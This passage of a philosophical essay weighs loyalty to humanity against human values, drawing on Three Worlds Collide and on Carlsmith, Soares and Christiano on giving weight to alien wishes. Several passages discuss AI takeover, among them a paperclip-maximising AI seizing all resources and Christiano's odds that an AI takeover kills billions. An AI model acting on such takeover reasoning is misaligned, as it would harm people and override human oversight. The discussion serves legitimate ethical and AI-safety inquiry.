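In Williams's story, loyalty to human beings and loyalty to human values can lead to different judgments. If the aliens remake humans painlessly and leave them happier, someone loyal only to human beings may have little to complain about, because everyone survives and does well. Someone who values what the aliens would remove has a strong objection. The situation is reversed if the aliens already love friendship, music and argument as humans do, and take our place after the last human has died peacefully, because human values would then survive without any human beings.

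The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view different from both, that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. On this view, nobody should demolish the Great Pyramid to build a finer one on the same spot. Cohen applied the idea to humans, saying he would not want to eliminate all of our bad features, partly because they belong to the package we cherish. This would be a reason to resist being remade, although he allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh it. But most people condemn envy, one of the traits he had in mind, so keeping human nature as it is can conflict with human values.

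The difference is clearer when a human agrees with the aliens. Suppose Marta thought long before the aliens arrived that cultural pride does more harm than good, and she supports their proposal to remove it. A resister tells her to stand by humanity. If he means human beings, she can reply that she is doing so, just as a mother who is loyal to her son may want him to change. If he means human values, he can't mean any values that a human holds, because that would include Marta's. He must mean the values that most humans hold, so he is asking her to act on values she rejects.

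An asymmetrist should tell Marta that she may act on her own values and side with the aliens, whereas a defender of species loyalty would tell her to side with the humans. The two positions are easy to confuse because most humans hold broadly human values, so both usually favor the same side.

Loyalty to human beings and acting on human values also face different objections. Loyalty to human beings can be compared to racism, because it favours some individuals over others on account of the group they belong to. Acting on human values need not favour humans. The crew members who wanted to rescue the Babyeaters' children were acting on human values for the sake of creatures made of crystal. A racist also acts on his own values, but one can object to those values without deciding whether loyalty to a group is ever a good reason.

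Marta's neighbours can therefore resist the plan because they value what it would destroy, without claiming that a human's pain matters more than an alien's. They can still give the aliens' wishes some weight, though not equal weight.

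## Joe Carlsmith's case for niceness: some weight, short of equal weight

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends giving some weight to the wishes of agents with alien values in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a nickname for the imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips. Carlsmith thinks an alien's wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill it, whatever else the alien wants. This reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it has some weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it.

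Carlsmith is arguing against a picture that he finds in much writing about the dangers of AI. In another essay from the same series, he sums it up as "hearts" competing for power, where an agent's heart is whatever it values. Hearts fight, trade and sometimes merge, none of them is objectively right, and the winner takes the galaxies. On this view, humans can complain that the wrong heart won, but not that Clippy grabs everything, because they would do the same for better ends.

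Carlsmith replies that better goals would not protect anybody. A utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of atoms produces the most pleasure, much as Clippy would turn them into paperclips. Most people have some other value that stops them from doing such things. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, whose society practises something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he would not slaughter them all to get out, even though he would object to what they do and be strong enough to kill them.

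### Caring about wishes and respecting boundaries

For Carlsmith, niceness includes responding directly to what others want. A nice species does not kill or enslave aliens, and it helps them on their own terms when it can do so with little sacrifice. He doesn't extend this to satisfying all preferences equally, partly because sadists' wishes would then count as much as anyone else's. He also distinguishes evil aims from merely meaningless ones, such as Clippy's.

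A small weight gives others little protection by itself. Suppose humans could clear an alien's warehouse of paperclips to make a park. The humans would gain 10 units of value and the alien would lose 40. If the humans give the alien's wishes one tenth the weight of their own, they count its loss as 4 and build the park.

Respect for boundaries would protect the warehouse. Carlsmith imagines the world divided into regions that properly belong to different agents, such as a body, a home or a country. He calls a preference about what other people do inside their own region a "meddling preference". Meddling preferences resemble the external preferences Dworkin wanted to leave out, but they are a narrower category. My wish that nobody burgle my neighbour is external, but it isn't meddling, because the burglar crosses my neighbour's boundary.

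Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an imaginary human sect that arose in the 1960s and loves paperclips. Its members are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their money filling their gardens and garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal asks whether they are breaking any laws or hurting anyone, and otherwise leaves them alone, as she would a stamp collector or a Mormon. She doesn't have to add up anyone's preferences. This tolerance is harder to justify under a theory that ranks whole worlds from better to worse, because the gardens are part of the world and could contain something better.

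Then he supposes that the sect prospers. Through fair trade and hard work it becomes more powerful than all other groups combined, and most of the future's resources go into paperclips, although everyone else keeps an ample garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, whereas Clippy's killing everyone is like an invasion. Other people may compete with the sect, but they may not use the force they could use against an invader. If differing values justified force, he says, the result would be constant violence, or everyone having the same values, or most likely violence to give everyone the same values.

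A person can care about someone's wishes without respecting her boundaries, and vice versa. A man may think his neighbour's hobby worthless and still leave her property alone. The Superhappies are more like a grandmother who rearranges her son's kitchen while he is at work, perhaps thinking only of his happiness.

### Niceness towards the Babyeaters

Babyeater children have wishes as well as the adults, so discounting all Babyeater wishes by the same fraction changes nothing within a family, where 99 children still outweigh one parent. The discount matters only when human wishes are counted too. In the earlier example with a billion Babyeater neighbours, just under a billion humans who cared equally strongly about saving the children could outweigh them. If Babyeater wishes count for a tenth as much as human ones, just under a hundred million humans are enough, but the children's fate still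 depends on how many individuals are on each side.

The discount can also hurt the children, even though only their parents hold the values that prompted it. Suppose a rescue would save 99 children but kill 20 humans. With equal weights it is worth doing, but if each Babyeater counts a tenth as much as a human, the children count for only 9.9 humans and the rescue doesn't go ahead.

Carlsmith can avoid this by discounting particular aims instead of whole creatures. He says that humans shouldn't adopt alien preferences as their own, especially when what the aliens like is evil, as eating a screaming child surely is. But the Babyeaters have the same word for mercy and for wrong, so by the same rule they would discount the wish to rescue the children. Niceness gives humans a reason to spare the adults' lives and help them grow crystal, but it doesn't determine which of the two species' wishes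 about the winnowing should be given weight.

Boundaries give a clearer answer about when to intervene. Parents may not torture their children, even in their own living room, and Carlsmith thinks some abuses justify crossing a national border too. He notices that such exceptions often exist to stop another boundary violation inside the first boundary, such as a parent eating a child. He also points out that Yudkowsky gave his aliens suffering victims rather than a harmless obsession. If Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip makers who never suffered but were never very happy either, Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave them alone, perhaps moving to another planet. So a person can support rescuing the Babyeater children without claiming a right to improve every species she meets.

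Carlsmith credits the humans in the story with looking for ways to save the babies while respecting Babyeater culture. That description is generous, since the crew considered killing most of the adults.

The Babyeaters would draw the boundary around the tribe's pen, while humans draw it around each child. Carlsmith doesn't claim his ethic is neutral between such views, and he expects drawing the lines will require specifically human values. Boundaries also help little in deciding which minds to create. If the Babyeaters redesigned their young to want to be eaten, it is hard to say whose boundary the parents would have crossed.

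Humans have a stronger case when they appeal to boundaries against the Superhappies. A boy who falls out of a tree and breaks his finger is in pain, but nobody has crossed his boundaries. The Superhappies could reply that his pain crosses theirs, because they feel it too, as a neighbour hears a drum through the wall. That reply is fair if the feeling reaches them whether they like it or not. If they suffer only because they know about his pain, they are closer to someone who is upset by the thought of Mormons. Refusing a child a safe painkiller is still an exception, since liberal societies sometimes overrule parents who withhold treatment.

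### Welcoming strange minds is a human value

Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023) in response to people who asked him why the future should have human values, as if he wanted to keep it for humans. He answered that he would count it as a win if the future were full of alien or artificial minds having their own sort of fun, even fun that he would struggle to understand. A human may like vanilla ice cream and also want everyone, aliens included, to have whatever they enjoy. The second wish is about others, but it is still a human value, and other minds may lack it, so humans could wish an alien ant-queen well even if she had no such wish for them.

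Soares's goodwill doesn't depend on getting any back. In 2022 he imagined ant-people who trade with humans only because an enforced treaty stops them from laying eggs in human corpses. He would be friendly to them anyway. This is an asymmetrist's reason for being kind, since it rests on one's own values and doesn't claim that the ant-people must feel the same.

Soares and Carlsmith differ over what kindness involves. Soares said he would rather satisfy the preferences of all fish in a way that led them to learn about friendship. Carlsmith wants to help others on their own terms, and a fish might not regard friendship as help.

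### Whether other minds would be slightly kind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's 2023 post. He accepted that an AI wouldn't automatically have cosmopolitan values, but thought the post gave the wrong impression about whether a powerful AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them. Humans care a little about what weak creatures want. They want actual cows to get what cows want, which is different from liking the look of cows. An AI that cared even that much might let humans carry on with a tiny share of the universe. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

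They disagreed first about how common slight kindness is. As Christiano understood Yudkowsky's argument, human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to calculate exactly what each favour was worth, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano took the argument to imply perhaps a 5 per cent chance of niceness in aliens and almost none in AI systems. He found it unconvincing because the only advanced minds anyone has observed, humans, turned out to be somewhat kind. As Soares tried to restate it, Christiano's reply started from a chance of about 50 per cent, which the list of accidents might reduce to 10 per cent but not to 0.1 per cent.

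One case is weak evidence, and this one wasn't chosen at random. People who wonder whether strangers will be kind probably belong to a species in which kindness matters, so they would find at least one kind species, their own, even if such species were rare. This weakens Christiano's argument but doesn't support a figure near zero.

They also disagreed about what slight kindness would achieve. Soares thought that humans who tried to grant very alien wishes would probably do badly by the aliens' own standards, because it is easy to ruin someone by giving them power before they have the wisdom to use it. Christiano replied that ordinary people who saw their help was unwelcome would try something else. Another participant said that anyone afraid of doing harm could just leave the aliens alone. A more worrying suggestion was that a mind with a trace of kindness might also take slight pleasure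 in its enemies' suffering.

Even reliable kindness may produce nothing if it is slight. Suppose a strong species gives a share s of its resources to a weak one, and counts the weak species' benefit at a fraction w of its own. If every unit of resources is equally useful, each unit it gives away costs it 1 and returns only w. For any w below 1, it gives nothing. Now suppose extra resources become less useful the more a species has, so that benefit grows with the logarithm of its share. The strong species then chooses s to maximise

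log(1 − s) + w·log(s)

which gives s = w / (1 + w). A weight of one in a thousand now earns the weak species about a thousandth of everything.

So Christiano's hope depends on whether the strong species values further gains less as it gets more. Carlsmith similarly says that agents whose utility quickly diminishes have much less to gain from competing for power. Clippy values its billionth paperclip as much as its first, so a little kindness of this sort would not make it leave anyone a single planet. A rule against taking what belongs to others could make it do so, because the rule doesn't compare gains and losses.

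### Rating an alien future

In 2022, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares gave what he called off-the-cuff odds on how well the future would go under different rulers. He thought it would go best by far if humans ran it with the help of a superintelligent AI that did what they ideally wanted. He ranked humans without such an AI second, a randomly chosen alien species third, and an AI that did not share human aims last. He suspected a large drop in value at each step.

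He also considered what would happen if humans never built a superintelligence. He gave a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that an AI which aliens had built and lost control of would do so, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep their part of the universe. Soares and Bensinger combined the three to get these odds, shown as percentages in the last column.

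| How good the future is | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95 per cent of its potential value | 1 | 3% |
| Less, but at least as good as many glorious human civilisations | 5 | 15% |
| Less, but at least as good as lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 7 | 21% |
| Less, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 5 | 15% |
| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 14 | 42% |
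| Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 3% |
| About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0% |

Most of the 42 per cent in the fifth row seems to come from doubts about consciousness. Soares put the odds that few advanced alien species are sentient, rather than many, at two or three to one, and he gave a one in four chance that his understanding of the matter contained huge mistakes.

Readers could enter their own estimates. One reader started but gave up, unsure whose idea of value the ratings were meant to use, and Bensinger told the reader to use their own. That is sensible, but it means a Babyeater could fill in the same table and give a Babyeater future the top rating without contradicting anyone.

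In a separate discussion of whether aliens could take humanity's place, one participant thought that if there is a logic behind utilitarianism, intelligent aliens should discover it too. Another replied that even a 20 per cent chance that it is peculiar to humans is enough to prefer a human future, other things being equal. The first answered that the size of the chance matters when deciding how much to spend on human survival. Suppose that if humans died out, aliens would replace them, with an 80 per cent chance of producing an equally good future and a 20 per cent chance of producing a worthless one. The human future is still better, but saving humanity is worth only a fifth of what it would be worth if there were no aliens.

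### "Value is Fragile" and the alien children

On 29 January 2009, the day before the first part of the novella appeared, Yudkowsky published the essay "Value is Fragile", in which he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morals shape it. A reader later noticed that this seems to contradict the story. The Babyeaters inherited nothing from human morals, yet the crew cares desperately about their children, whereas nobody would fight a war to stop aliens from scattering heaps of pebbles.

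Some people answered that fiction isn't evidence about aliens. The reader agreed, but said the objection didn't depend on the story. An octopus's life matters less to him than a human's, but more than a microscopic paperclip does. Natural selection will often produce creatures that feel pleasure and pain, so a universe full of evolved aliens probably isn't as worthless as one full of paperclips.

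Another participant then distinguished whether humans value other beings' welfare from whether those beings share human values, which removes most of the contradiction. The crew cares about the Babyeaters' welfare, and it rejects their aims largely because it cares about the welfare of their children. Someone with no concern for Babyeaters would see a galaxy of winnowing pens only as a waste of space, while the Lady Sensory would find it far worse than an empty galaxy. She can agree with Yudkowsky that alien goals would produce a terrible future and still care about every alien in it.

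His wording is still too strong. If the welfare of aliens matters, a galaxy of contented pebble sorters has some worth, even if their heaps are pointless. Yudkowsky argued in the essay that value has many parts, and that a mind which lacked only the human dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. That is a good reason to think such a future would fall far short of what was possible. But it would be worth "almost nothing" only if the pleasure in that experience counts for almost nothing, or if nobody feels it.

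One participant did think that alien welfare would count for nothing if humans died out and octopuses built a civilisation with art, music and science. He said the civilisation would contain nothing of value because no humans would be around to value it. His opponent imagined a switch that decided whether the octopuses or nobody came after humanity, and said he would pay something to set it to the octopuses. People can care now about what happens after they die, as they do when they make a will, so the absence of humans doesn't show that the civilisation would have no value.

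The distinction between welfare and aims also shows where Soares disagrees with equal weight. He imagines that the ant-people are about to annihilate a weaker species, the Fuzzies. He says a cosmopolitan should care about the welfare of both species and protect the Fuzzies, by trade if possible, but should not give up some of her compassion to compromise with the ant-people's lack of it. A symmetrist who gave the two attitudes equal weight would have to make that compromise.

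### Choosing a number between zero and one

If aliens' wishes count for more than nothing but less than a human's, something has to determine how much they count. Soares uses human values to decide, and he says he knows of no other standard. For example, he thinks that if humans controlled three times as many stars as their alien neighbours, they probably should not give away a third of their stars to make the shares equal. He believes that humans value fairness a great deal, but that the gift would usually sacrifice too much of what else they value. The ant-people could use their own values in the same way and conclude that other species' wishes count for nothing.

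Some people would weight a creature's values by how sentient it is. In an online discussion of which beings a powerful AI should serve, one person observed that few humans want a mollusc's values to count equally with their own, but thought that if only a quarter of a society's thinking, feeling members were human, it would clearly be wrong to treat the rest as an afterthought. Weighting by sentience distinguishes molluscs from people, but it gives Babyeaters and Superhappies at least as much weight as humans. Carlsmith also hesitates to make sentience a requirement, because aliens might look for a slightly different property, fail to find it in humans, and conclude that humans don't matter.

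He suggests that humans should try to be the sort of agents that aliens would not fear if they were about to create us. This is close to equal rule, and it may demand more than he wants. Suppose a stronger species can take something worth g to itself from a weaker one that loses L. Before knowing whether it will be the stronger or the weaker, a species has to choose a rule for both. If it expects to be the stronger with probability q, it gains from a rule that allows the taking when

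q·g > (1 − q)·L

This amounts to giving the weaker side's loss a weight of (1 − q)/q. A species with an even chance of being on either side should choose an equal weight of 1, while one that is 90 per cent sure of being the stronger should choose one ninth. So the argument supports a weight between zero and one, but only for species that expect to be the stronger side, which is a poor basis for niceness.

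Carlsmith uses boundaries to justify giving aliens' values less than equal weight without appealing to who is stronger. He can spend his own resources on his own projects and accept that aliens will do the same with theirs. Both sides follow the same rule, and neither has to give weight to the other's projects. But the rule doesn't settle how to divide things nobody owns yet, such as distant galaxies, or how to divide property when some owners are much richer than others. Carlsmith asks whether a government could tax rich paperclip makers to help many poor staple makers, and he leaves the question open.

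His other remarks rule out both ends of the range. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should do what all humans would want if they knew more and thought longer. Carlsmith thinks that if humans already share the world with AI systems that are moral patients, those systems should plausibly have a say too. If having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers. At the other end, he warns that a future could respect everybody's rights and still contain no love, joy or beauty, because nobody who cared about them had enough power to sustain them. People who value these things therefore can't give everything away. They have to keep enough to sustain what they love, and how much they need depends on what they love.
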